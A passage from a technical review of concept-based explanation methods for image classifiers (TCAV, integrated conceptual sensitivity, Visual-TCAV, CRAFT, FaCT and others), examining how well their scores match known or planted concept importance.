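ICS shrinks when the CAV's direction is slightly wrong, and CAVs are harder to estimate in wide layers. Schrouff and colleagues measured this on the bars by varying n/d, the number of training examples for the CAV divided by the number of activations in the layer. When they reduced n/d from 30 to 0.1, the contrast fell from 45% to 15%.

Most users of TCAV have even fewer examples than that. In a layer with 2,048 activations, a ratio of 30 would require about 61,000 pictures, and a ratio of 0.1 would require about 205. A typical set of 100 pictures gives a ratio of 0.05. Some earlier layers of ResNet50 have hundreds of thousands of activations, which makes the ratio even smaller. In large networks with few concept pictures, Schrouff and colleagues sometimes got values below 0.1%.

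Adding altered copies of the concept pictures, with random flips and changes to contrast, brightness, hue and saturation, partly solved the problem. With the concept-forgetting baseline, this raised the ICS contrasts on BAM in most layers, especially the deeper ones. With a black image as the baseline, the gain was marginal. The sign-based contrasts didn't consistently improve, and changing the regularisation of the classifier didn't make ICS larger.

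Altered copies are an easy remedy, but they contain no new objects or backgrounds, so they can't correct a property that all the original pictures share. The alterations also have to suit the concept. Random hue changes are harmless in examples of "dog" but would ruin examples of "red".

When a wide layer is tested with few examples, an ICS near zero is weak evidence that the network ignores a concept. The analyst can check by adding examples. If the score keeps rising, the earlier value was too low.

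### Is the path integral responsible?

ICS differs from the original score in two ways. It replaces the gradient at the input with an integral along a path, and it replaces the count of signs with an average that takes size into account. This makes four possible combinations:

| | Count the signs | Average the values |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient at the input** | Sign-based TCAV score | Average conceptual sensitivity |
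| **Integral along a path** | Share of inputs with positive ICS | Global ICS score |

Schrouff and colleagues' contrast tables include only the sign-based TCAV score and the global ICS score. They plotted the raw sensitivities of the bars but did not calculate contrasts for the average sensitivity. Without this control, we can't rule out that most of the improvement came from taking the size of the sensitivities into account.

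The example with w = (4, 0) suggests that averaging alone would have helped a good deal. With a slightly tilted CAV, colour's average sensitivity is a tenth of orientation's, compared with a hundredth for ICS and the maximum-entropy baseline.

The path integral handles saturation and gives scores on the scale of the probability, but this example doesn't test those advantages. Raw sensitivities depend on the scale of each network's logits, so a fair control would first have to rescale them within each network, for instance by dividing them by the sensitivity to a concept the network is known to use.

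The rescaling has to preserve differences in size between concepts. The magnitude score in Captum does not, because it equals 1 whenever all the sensitivities are positive, however small they are, so in the example it would be no better than the sign count.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability*, also from 2021, replaces only the gradient, measuring instead how the output changes when the activations move a certain distance along the CAV. It subtracts 0.5 from the score for the dataset so that 0 means an irrelevant concept, which suggests that the score still counts how often the change is positive. If so, a slightly tilted colour CAV in the example would score 0.5 or −0.5, the two extremes, because a step along it moves every image's output in the same direction.

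Later studies have tested raw or smoothed sensitivities, but not alongside ICS. Schnoor and colleagues' smoothed scores, which use no path integral, were steadier but hardly changed the ranking of concepts. In 2022, *CEBaB* compared raw sensitivities and several other explanations with the measured effects of edits to restaurant reviews, and most methods could not beat a simple baseline.

*Concept Gradient* (2022) used a synthetic example in which each concept's importance was known and the same for every input. Raw sensitivities along CAVs estimated this importance less accurately than a method that lets the concept depend non-linearly on the activations. Sensitivities can therefore be inaccurate even when their size is taken into account, if a single direction represents the concept badly. ICS has the same weakness because it uses the same CAV.

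### What the contrast score favours

The way Schrouff and colleagues calculated the contrast puts the sign-based score at a disadvantage. In the last layer of a two-class network, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1, so the difference between two scores can never be the ideal of 0.5. Only an average over many runs, which Kim and colleagues recommended, could equal 0.5. The resampled contrasts show how unstable one run is, but not how far the usual average would be from the truth.

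On BAM, the published formula subtracts the irrelevant concept's highest score over all ten classes. With sign-based scores, this means the contrast could never be above 0 in the last layer. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so a step along a CAV that raises some of them must lower others. The class whose weights have the largest dot product with the CAV gains probability for every image, so the score subtracted is always 1, the maximum.

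Yet the median contrasts for birds and dogs in that layer are 1.00, which requires a score of 0 for all ten scene classes. The actual calculation must have differed from the formula. It may have used logits instead of probabilities, or some of the CAVs may have been all zeros, which is possible with the sparse classifiers that Schrouff and colleagues trained. All-zero CAVs would also give an ICS of zero, making ICS look good for a trivial reason.

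This explanation wouldn't cover the scene concepts, because the deep layers of the object classifier still encoded the scenes and the classifiers could detect them. ICS did best on exactly those concepts, with contrasts of 0.83 to 0.92 in the last layer. These results and the colour results on the bars are the best evidence that ICS can identify a concept that a network encodes but doesn't use.

### Zebras and basketball

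Schrouff and colleagues also applied ICS to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Stripes scored high for zebras with both methods. The sign-based scores for "zigzagged" and "dotted" were 0.0002 and 0.176 in EfficientNet, which suggests that these patterns count against the zebra class. But the ICS values for both patterns overlapped with those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

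They took this as a hint that ICS is better at separating meaningful concepts from noise, but nobody knows the true effect of zigzags on this network. If zigzags do lower the zebra score a little, the sign count was right and ICS missed the effect.

For the basketball class, the sign-based score was 1 for the ball, jersey, floor and hoop, so it could not rank them. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, which is plausible because many ImageNet photographs of basketball show only a ball.

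The sign-based scores were also high for two sensitive concepts, 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race, but their ICS values were indistinguishable from noise. The CAV for race separated its examples with only about 75% accuracy, compared with about 99% for the game-related concepts, and a poor CAV lowers ICS whether or not the network uses the concept. The low ICS values are therefore no reason to stop looking for bias, and Schrouff and colleagues say that their result does not prove the network unbiased.

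### Predicting a network's answers

In the user study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 images and guessed whether a network would label each one a zebra. Everyone received basic facts about the network, such as its 92% success rate on zebra photographs. One group saw no explanations, a second saw global ICS scores for six concepts, and a third saw the global scores and the local ICS scores for each image.

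| Explanations | Participants | Correct guesses | Agreement between participants (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Global | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

(A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.)

The local scores clearly helped people predict the network's answers. Most of the gain came from images the network labelled correctly, where people's accuracy was 84% with both kinds of explanation and 66% with none. On images it mislabelled, the increase from 68% to 74% was not statistically significant.

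The study provides little evidence about whether global scores are faithful. Participants who saw only global scores did slightly worse than those who saw none, but that doesn't show the scores were wrong. As Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge, a statement about zebras in general may not help much in judging one odd image. No group saw sign-based scores, so the study can't show which of the two global scores is better.

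Even the local scores may have helped only because participants could guess "not zebra" whenever they saw no large scores, without considering what the concepts meant. ICS depends on how much the predicted probability changes between the baseline and the image, so if the network gives both a very low probability of "zebra", all the concepts will usually score close to zero. For one image, which showed a cross between a donkey and a zebra, every concept scored zero and the network did not predict "zebra". Showing another group the same scores with the concept names shuffled would have tested this explanation.

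### Since 2021

No published work seems to have replicated the contrasts on BARS and BAM. Later work has mainly described ICS or adapted the idea. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) defines the global ICS score and describes ICS as related to integrated gradients in the same way that TCAV is related to the plain gradient. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* describes the method and its two concept-specific baselines.

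*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) applies integrated gradients in TCAV but does not test the result against known importance. The closest later test is in *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which found that the sign-based score failed to follow known changes in a concept's importance, but it tested a related score of its own instead of ICS. The sign count remains in use, for instance in *E-TCAV* (2026).

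The case for ICS therefore still rests mostly on the original experiments, which support different conclusions under different conditions:

| Condition | Effect on ICS | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes a concept without using it, and the examples are balanced | Stays near zero, while the sign count can jump between 0 and 1 | Colour on the bars; scenes in the deep layers of the BAM object classifier |
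| The unused concept is correlated with the label | Probably above zero, though below the score of a used concept | Calculation only |
| Deep layer | Reliably higher in the network that needs the concept | All six BAM concepts in conv5 and the last layer |
| Early layer of a large network | Often indistinguishable from zero, and no better than the sign count | BAM, conv3 and conv4 |
| Black-image baseline | Contrast of 0.15 to 0.21 | BAM, last layer |
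| Maximum-entropy baseline | Contrast of 0.03 to 0.06, with a different order of concepts | BAM, last layer |
| Baseline that the network already assigns to the class | Little or nothing left to attribute | Predictions for a white image in the bar network |
| Larger λ | Higher scores, until irrelevant concepts score high too | Formula; the BAM contrasts use only λ = 100 |
| Fewer examples per activation | Contrast falls from 45% to 15% | Bars, ratio reduced from 30 to 0.1 |
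| Altered copies of the concept pictures | Higher contrasts in most layers, but little gain with a black image | BAM |

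## Other global scores built from local attributions

ICS is one of several methods that score a concept on single predictions, then average the scores. The others use the CAV differently or replace it with directions that an algorithm finds in the activations. Visual-TCAV has the most direct test of these others against a partly known answer.

### Visual-TCAV step by step

*Visual-TCAV* first appeared in 2024, and its newest version dates from 2026. The method is for convolutional networks, in which a layer's activations form a stack of grids, the feature maps. Each map shows how strongly one channel responds at each position in the picture. The calculation has seven steps:

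1. Subtract the average activations of random images from those of the concept images. This difference of means is the CAV.
2. Average the CAV over all positions, which leaves one number per channel.
3. Multiply each feature map of the image by its channel's number, add up the results and set negative values to zero. This gives a concept map, which shows where the network detects the concept. Rescale it so that 0 is a typical high value for the random images and 1 is a typical high value for the concept images.
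4. Compute integrated gradients of the class logit for every activation in the layer, with a baseline in which all activations are zero.
5. Set negative attributions to zero. Rescale the rest so that they add up to the rise in this class's logit from the baseline, divided by the largest rise of any class.
6. Turn the numbers from step 2 into channel weights by setting negative ones to zero and dividing by the largest. At each position, multiply the attributions by these weights, add them up and multiply the sum by the concept map. The total over all positions is the local score.
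7. Average the local scores over many images of the class, for example 200.

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, and the attributions for the predicted class add up to 1. They are 0.5 for the first channel and 0.3 for the second at the left position, and 0.1 for each channel at the right position. If the channel weights for "striped" are 1 and 0.2, and the concept map is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the score is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56.

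The analyst can use the concept map to spot a bad CAV. If the map for "pews" highlights the ceiling, the example pictures probably shared something besides pews.

If a concept appears in only some pictures of a class, such as pews in churches, the average includes only the pictures that show it. The score then measures how much pews matter when they are present. A global score for all church pictures would be lower because many show only the outside of the building.

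The score is also fairly stable. Reducing the concept examples from 120 to 30 for "striped" and from 75 to 30 for "steeple" changed it by less than 0.01 on average. Adding random pictures to the concept set also made little difference. The formula explains this, because random pictures mostly shorten a difference of means, and dividing by the largest weight cancels the shortening.

### Networks trained on tagged pictures

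The faithfulness test is a new version of the 2017 caption experiment by Kim and colleagues. It has the same three classes (zebras, taxis and cucumbers), but the tag is now the first letter of the class name in a coloured square, with a random size and position. The researchers trained five networks, one each on data with tags in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the images.

They then tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged images per class (taxis with a Z, cucumbers with a T and zebras with a C). They inferred that a network relied more on the object than on the tag if it still classified these images correctly, and more on the tag if its accuracy collapsed.

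The researchers chose concept examples that separated objects from tags. For the cucumber concept, they compared pictures of cucumbers with pictures of the other two classes with random tags. For the T tag, they compared random pictures containing a T with pictures of all three classes containing one of the other tags.

Accuracy fell in every class as tags became more common in training. It fell fastest for cucumbers, and the networks mistook most of them for taxis, so even a modest share of tagged images made the networks rely on the T. The Visual-TCAV scores largely followed these changes. The scores for the cucumber and the T tag closely matched the accuracy results, the score for the zebra rose and fell with accuracy, and the score for the C tag moved in the opposite direction. For taxis, accuracy stayed high in every network except the one trained with tags on all its images, and the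 taxi score followed the same pattern.

The sign-based TCAV score was correct for the network trained without tags, where it was high for the objects and neutral or negative for the tags. But the object scores hardly differed among the first four networks, even though accuracy had fallen, and in the networks trained with tags the score was also high for the tags.

This comparison may put TCAV at a disadvantage. The scores came from the last convolutional layer, and the next layer averages each feature map. If the final classifier is linear, as is usual in this design, only linear steps follow, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. Integrated gradients then also become simpler, since each attribution is the activation times the gradient. The path integral therefore can't explain why Visual-TCAV did better in this case, so the improvement must come from using the size of the contributions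 and from looking only where the concept appears.

### The unused tag

The network trained on fully tagged images did not use the Z. It classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not the image contained a Z. But every zebra image in the training data had a Z, so the Z was correlated with the label. The sign-based score did badly on the coloured bars when an unused concept was correlated with the label in this way, whereas Visual-TCAV gave the Z a score near zero.

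The result is encouraging, but this case is easier than the bars, where the network encoded the unused colour perfectly. The network trained on tags may barely have encoded the Z, and that alone would leave the concept map almost empty and the score close to zero.

The Z also shows how approximate the ground truth is. This network was reacting to the missing T, so neither the Z nor the taxi mattered. But its accuracy collapsed on the wrongly tagged taxis, which had a Z, so the accuracy rule implies that the Z mattered more than the taxi. The researchers found the right answer only by looking at how the network handled images with no C or T.

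Accuracy on wrongly tagged images shows which of two cues the network follows when they conflict, but not how much each contributes when they agree, so it provides no correct value to compare with a score such as 0.4. The test also used only one network for each share of tagged images, and another trained on the same data might have learned a different mix of cues.

### What happens to negative contributions

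Visual-TCAV keeps only the evidence in favour of a class. Suppose three concepts, each with its own channel, change a class's logit by +10, +2 and −8 from the baseline, for a net rise of 4. If that is the largest rise of any class, the rescaled contributions are 10/12, 2/12 and 0. The third concept cancelled two thirds of what the others added, but it gets the same score as a concept that has no effect on the logit.

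In the tag experiment, the fully tagged network recognised zebras by the absence of a C and a T. In such a network, a T lowers the zebra logit. This is the most important fact about how the network identifies zebras, but the score for T towards the zebra class can't show this because it can't go below zero. The sign-based score can at least show the direction of the effect.

Removing negative weights also prevents errors from cancelling out. Suppose the CAV for a meaningless concept has 2,048 random, normally distributed entries. Once the negative ones are removed, about half its channel weights are zero and the rest are positive. Dividing by the largest weight makes the average about 0.12. If the class's attributions add up to 1 and are spread evenly over the channels, the score would then be around 0.12 wherever the concept map is 1. Low scores therefore need to be compared with those of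 random CAVs before anyone can call them neutral. In the researchers' stability test, the largest amount of random pictures slightly raised the score, which they attribute partly to noise in the background.

When a CAV is slightly tilted, the method is less strict than ICS. In the network that uses only orientation, the colour CAV (0.1, 0.995) would give the orientation channel a weight of 0.1, so colour could score a tenth as much as orientation, compared with a hundredth under ICS. The method's advantage is that a poor CAV reduces a relevant concept's score less than it would under ICS.

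As with ICS, the scores for overlapping concepts such as "car" and "wheel" can't be added up, which *Visual-TCAV* acknowledges.

A further experiment tested whether the explanations communicate the right answer. The researchers took the networks trained with no tags and with tags on every image, 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis, and three kinds of explanation. They asked GPT-5, a language model that can read images, whether the object or the tag was more important:

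| Explanation | Correct | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98% | 1% |
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 15% |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 66% | 0% |

A "don't know" answer counted as wrong. The Visual-TCAV explanations included a number for each concept, so the model could answer by picking the concept with the larger number. The test confirms that this concept was nearly always the correct answer for the two extreme networks, but it provides no evidence about the three in between.

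### Attribution in concept space

The methods so far need an analyst who knows which concepts to test. Alternatively, an algorithm can split the activations into recurring parts, which people then name. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that estimating concept importance then becomes an ordinary attribution problem.

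The algorithm looks for directions v₁, …, vₖ such that the activations of every image are approximately a weighted sum of them:

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The coefficient uᵢ measures how much of concept i the image contains. Fel and colleagues prefer non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires the coefficients and directions to be non-negative, so an image can't contain a negative amount of a concept. People name a concept by looking at the images with the highest coefficients for it.

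The rest of the network now takes the coefficients as its input. Any method that attributes a prediction to pixels can therefore attribute it to concepts instead:

- The gradient is the slope of the logit with respect to uᵢ. This is TCAV's conceptual sensitivity before the signs are counted.
- Gradient times input multiplies that slope by uᵢ.
- Integrated gradients multiply uᵢ by the average slope on the way from a baseline of zero.
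- Occlusion is the drop in the logit when uᵢ becomes zero.
- RISE scales the concepts down at random many times and averages the output over the cases in which concept i keeps its full strength.
- The Sobol index also scales the concepts down at random. It is the share of the resulting variance in the output that involves concept i, alone or in combination with others.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods using three tests adapted from work on pixel attributions. Concept deletion sets the coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring concept, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the scores. Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them in the same order, so a faster rise means better scores. The third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in output with the sum of each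 group's scores.

### Why several methods are optimal at the penultimate layer

After the penultimate layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It is therefore also a weighted sum of the coefficients. If wᵢ is the change in the logit for one unit of concept i, then

logit = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uₖwₖ + constant

Take an invented image with three concepts and a constant of zero:

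| Concept | Coefficient uᵢ | Weight wᵢ | Contribution uᵢwᵢ | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 0.09 |
| C | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.09 |

The logit is 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. Removing a concept changes the logit by exactly its contribution, whichever other concepts remain, so the best order for deletion is the order of the contributions. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all rank the concepts by uᵢwᵢ, and RISE gives the same ranking on a different scale. Fel and colleagues proved that these four methods are optimal on all three tests at this layer. Shapley values, which average a concept's effect over every order in which concepts can be added, would also equal the contributions, though they are not among the measures in the paper.

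The plain gradient is not optimal, because it ignores how much of the concept the image contains. It ranks B first, with a weight of 5, although the image has very little of B. The Sobol index has a different problem. In a weighted sum it is proportional to the square of the contribution, so B and C tie even though one supports the class and the other counts against it. The deletion test shows the cost of both errors:

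| Ranking | Start | After 1st deletion | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution: A, B, C | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| By gradient: B, A, C | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| By Sobol index, with C before B: A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In earlier layers, the effect of removing a concept can depend on which others remain. Suppose concepts A, B and C have values a, b and c, and the output is the larger of 4a and 4b, plus c. For an image with a = b = c = 1, the output is 5. Removing A alone changes nothing, because B still supplies the 4, and the same is true of B. Occlusion therefore gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 1. Deleting the concepts in the order of these scores, C, A, B, takes the output from 5 to 4, 4 and 0. The order A, B, C would give 5, 1 and 0, which has a lower average. Ranking by Shapley values, which are 2, 2 and 1, gives this better order, but it can be wrong for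 other functions, and no method is guaranteed to find the best order once concepts interact.

The experiments by Fel and colleagues fit this account. They applied eight importance methods to four successive blocks of a ResNet50, and results on all three tests were better on average towards the end of the network.

Even at the penultimate layer, the proof concerns the output computed from the reconstructed activations. The reconstruction is far from perfect, with a relative error in the last layer of a ResNet50 of 0.57 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.54 for principal component analysis, which allows negative values.

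### From images to classes

Fel and colleagues also propose two ways to summarise the local scores for a class. The prevalence of a concept depends on how often it is the most important one in an image, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90% of the images. A concept that looked like a pile of round, yellow objects was much less reliable, with an accuracy of 40%.

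Reliability helps find the causes of errors, which an average score would hide. But prevalence shares a weakness with the sign-based TCAV score because both are counts. A concept that comes a close second in every image has a prevalence of zero.

### Deletion tests and planted truth

The main comparison of TCAV and Sobol rankings comes from an earlier paper, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). *CRAFT* argues that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and noisier in layers further from the output. It therefore replaces TCAV's directional derivatives with Sobol indices, which need only the network's outputs. On more than 100,000 images, the Sobol ranking gave better deletion and insertion curves than the TCAV ranking.

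This test is impressively large compared with the handful of networks trained on bars or tags. It also uses ordinary photographs and doesn't require knowing what the network should have learned. But it resembles Sobol indices, one of the two methods it compares. Sobol indices measure the effect of scaling concepts down in the activations, and deletion scales them down to zero. TCAV measures the effect of a tiny change at the original input, so it was always likely to do worse.

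The larger difference from planted truth is that the researcher removes a direction from the activations instead of changing the picture. As with the concept-occluding baseline for ICS, removing a "stripes" direction that includes brightness can change the output of a network that uses only brightness. The deletion test would correctly show that the direction matters, but it would still be wrong to explain the output by stripes.

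Removing concepts can also produce combinations of activations that no picture would cause, especially towards the end of the test, when few concepts remain. The network's output for these combinations may be weak evidence of how it handles real pictures.

So deletion tests can show that one ranking of a given set of directions is better than another, but not that the directions have the right names. They remain a common benchmark. For example, *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) reports that its method does better than earlier ones on both the deletion and the insertion test.

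### Contributions that add up exactly

One way to avoid approximate importance scores is to build a network whose output is a sum of concept contributions. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining a B-cos network with a sparse autoencoder. The layers of a B-cos network have no constant terms. For any one image, the whole network acts like a single set of weights applied to the input, though these weights differ between images. The sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few concepts from a list of 8,192 or 16,384.

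The later layers receive only this rewritten version. Each concept's contribution to a logit is its activation times its weight for that image, and the contributions sum exactly to the logit. This works at any layer, not just the penultimate one. Accuracy on ImageNet drops by less than 3 percentage points compared with the original B-cos networks.

All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When a network misclassified a picture of basketball as volleyball, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could see that concepts such as "ball" and "jerseys" had contributed to the logits for both classes.

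FaCT's exact contributions can also be used to check approximate measures. The researchers deleted concepts in order of importance, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The logit and accuracy fell faster when the order came from the exact contributions than when it came from plain gradients or Sobol indices. The gap was larger in earlier layers, where the approximations have no guarantee.

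Part of the gap came from a few concepts that were active in every image. Deleting them ruined the predictions immediately, but a concept that is always present doesn't help explain why the network labels one image a zebra and another a taxi. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the predictions no longer collapsed suddenly, but the exact contributions still gave the best ranking.

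The comparison is less informative about approximate measures in general. It included the plain gradient but left out gradient times input and integrated gradients, which, unlike the plain gradient, are optimal in the linear case. The Sobol indices were also at a disadvantage. Because there were so many concepts, the researchers used only 4 sets of random samples instead of the 32 used in CRAFT, and even 4 sets took more than 32,000 runs of the network for each image.

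Even when contributions add up exactly to a network's output, they don't predict exactly how the output would change without a concept. A B-cos unit, for example, multiplies the usual weighted sum by a measure of how well the input matches the weights. In a simple version with weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4), the match is perfect (1), so the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If the first input becomes 0, the weighted sum falls to 3.2 and the match falls to 0.8, so the output is 2.56. The contribution of 1.8 correctly describes the first input's part in the original output, but removing that input lowers the output by 2.44.

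FaCT also can't explain a network that somebody has already trained in the ordinary way. Its exactness applies to its own architecture.

### Two methods without a planted truth

*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) combines TCAV with LIME, which explains a prediction by hiding random parts of the image. It divides the image into small regions, hides different subsets of them, and fits two linear models. Both use the visible regions as input, but one predicts the class output and the other predicts the conceptual sensitivity. If the same regions matter in both models, the prediction probably depends on the concept. The concept dependency score is the correlation between the two sets of coefficients, multiplied by the conceptual sensitivity of the full image.

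This adds a map of the concept and a score for single images. However, multiplying a negative correlation by a negative sensitivity gives a positive score.

Shukla and colleagues mainly checked whether the average score agreed with TCAV, which is weak evidence given TCAV's own errors. The two also disagreed on zebras, where TCAV ranks stripes above grassland in all three networks but the average score ranks grassland first in two of them. Shukla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on data in which women smiled more often than men. The average score was highest for smiling women (0.013) and lowest for smiling men (0.004), which fits the bias in the data. But they didn't measure how much the classifier relied on gender, so they had no known importance to compare the scores with.

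Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from a method that passes the class output backwards through the network and divides it among the units that produced it. Concept relevance propagation follows only the part that flows through a chosen channel. This gives a map of where that channel mattered, and summing the map gives a number for how much the channel contributed. To show what the channel stands for, they display the pictures in which it contributed most, which may not be the ones that activate it most strongly. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the most relevant channel responded to dotted textures.

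The method needs no concept examples, but it assumes that a channel or group of channels corresponds to something people can recognise. Achtibat and colleagues tested it by finding channels that responded to an irrelevant image feature and switching them off to see how much the prediction depended on them. They also compared it with ordinary attribution maps in a user study. Switching off channels is an intervention, but like concept deletion it takes place inside the network. Also, nobody had planted the feature or measured its importance in advance.

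The tests of these methods therefore differ in how independent the standard of comparison is:

| Method | Local ingredient | Kind of truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | Integrated gradients on feature maps, weighted by the CAV and masked by the concept map | Accuracy of five networks on wrongly tagged images | Largely followed accuracy; near zero for the unused Z |
| Attribution in concept space | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion or RISE | Output after deleting or inserting concepts in the activations | Proved optimal at the penultimate layer; no guarantee earlier |
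| CRAFT | Sobol indices | Deletion and insertion on over 100,000 images | Better ranking than TCAV |
| FaCT | Contributions that add up to the logit | Deletion on 50 classes with 8 images each | Better ranking than plain gradients and Sobol indices |
| CAVLI | LIME coefficients and conceptual sensitivity | None measured; agreement with TCAV and with a bias in the training data | Partial agreement |
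| Concept relevance propagation | Share of the output that flows through a channel | Effect of switching off channels | No test on planted truth |

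## Measuring true concept effects in realistic images and text

A program can redraw any coloured-bar image in the other colour, so the true effect of colour is easy to measure. Researchers can't photograph the same zebra without its stripes, or collect the review a diner would have written if the food had been better. Instead, they have rendered more elaborate scenes, edited photographs with generative models, paid people to rewrite texts, and had language models write texts from known facts. These inputs are more realistic than the bars, but the true effects are less certain.

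### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth used the approach most similar to the one with the bars. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species with random backgrounds, lighting and camera angles. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can render a scene again without the beak, for example. The resulting drop in the logit of the correct species measures how important the beak was for that prediction.

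A bird without a beak would normally be an unusual input, and the network might react to its strangeness. Hesse and colleagues therefore put birds with missing parts into the training set and counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. This solves the problem only for researchers who train the network themselves.

A heat map is scored by adding up its values within each part, ranking the five parts by these sums, and comparing that ranking with the one by measured importance. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Suppose removing the tail, wings, beak, feet and eyes lowers the logit by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. An explanation that swaps the tail and the wings in the ranking scores 0.95. Only the order counts, so it would still score 0.95 if it rated the wings a hundred times as important as the tail.

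Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Integrated gradients had the best average across all tests among the methods that work with any network, but every method ranked the parts poorly. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heat map may be too simple to describe what a network does.

The measured importances may also be part of the problem. Hesse and colleagues picked the 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the species differ from every other species in at least two parts, so any four of their parts are enough to identify them. A network that had learned the task perfectly would be just as certain of these species after one part was removed. The ranking test would then depend entirely on small remaining differences in the logit, which training barely constrains.

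The test also covers only parts and single predictions. Researchers can sum a heat map over a beak, but a concept such as "striped" may have no region of its own. To check a TCAV score, they would have to average the measured drops over a whole species and build a CAV for each part.

### Removing a concept from a photograph

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated pictures could replace photographs as concept examples. They used four classifiers trained on ordinary photographs and paired 41 concepts with suitable classes, such as "spotted" with dalmatians. Three image generators produced 200 pictures of each concept from a text prompt.

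Generated pictures were only partly successful as replacements for photographs. Their CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59 with CAVs from photographs, depending on the generator. The generated pictures were also less varied. CAVs from two separate batches of them were more alike than CAVs from two equally large batches of photographs.

The effect on the sign-based TCAV score depended on the concept. These are averages over the four networks, with two layers each:

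| Concept and class | Photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeple, church | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Spotted, dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Dotted, dalmatian | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Woven, overskirt | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

Pictures from Flux suggest that "woven" slightly favours the overskirt class, while photographs suggest that it counts against the class. Photographs can also give inconsistent results. "Dotted" and "spotted" mean nearly the same thing, but with photographs one scores 0.17 for dalmatians and the other 0.94. The dotted pictures came from a collection of textures and the spotted ones from a web search.

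Astolfi and colleagues also instructed GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept completely from each class photograph and otherwise keep the picture as similar as possible. After the edit, the Visual-TCAV score fell by 0.031 on average when the concept examples were photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 when they were generated. Across concepts and classifiers, larger drops in the score tended to accompany larger drops in the class probability, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

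They used this correlation to check that the editing had worked. It is only limited evidence that Visual-TCAV is faithful, because part of it follows from how the method scales its attributions. Visual-TCAV scales them to the rise in the class's logit, relative to the largest rise of any class. If an edit damages the picture and makes the class less likely, the scores of all concepts therefore tend to fall with the probability. Measuring how much an unrelated concept's score drops after the same edit would show how much of the correlation comes from this scaling. A more direct test of faithfulness would compare the concept's score on the unedited photographs with the drop in probability after the edit.

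Some of the concepts are also hard to separate from the class. Removing "sphere" from a golf ball or "feline" from a leopard removes most of what defines the class, so a large drop in probability is unsurprising.

### What else the editor changes

An editing model can change more than the concept it is meant to edit. Suppose a network's zebra logit is 2s + 3g, where s is the amount of stripes and g the amount of dry grass, and both are 1 in a photograph. Removing only the stripes would lower the logit by 2. If the editor also replaces half the dry grass with green grass, the logit falls by 3.5, and the analyst attributes the whole drop to stripes. If the logit were just 3g, the network would ignore stripes, but the same edit would still lower the logit by 1.5. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the network uses stripes, which is the kind of error the ground truth should help to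 detect.

These errors can be as large as the effects under study. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues encoded real images and regenerated them with the concept switched, and their estimates of its effect were off by about 0.2 on average.

The analyst can have the editor redraw the photograph without removing anything and subtract the resulting change in the logit. This works only if both edits have the same side effects, which is doubtful when one repaints the whole animal and the other leaves it alone. The analyst can also run classifiers for other concepts, such as grass, before and after the edit, which can reveal side effects the analyst thought to look for.

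Even accurately edited photographs may also differ from the images the network was trained on. A zebra without stripes is unlike the training images, and the editing may leave traces on its flank. Hesse and colleagues trained on incomplete examples, but this is not possible for an existing network.

One way to avoid editing is to compare explanations with human annotations of unedited photographs. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) did this in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* for networks that classify birds through concepts. In many cases, even the concepts rated most important were absent from the picture. This may indicate an error but does not prove one, because a network can rely on the absence of a concept, as the network in the Visual-TCAV experiment did when it recognised zebras by the lack of a C or a T.

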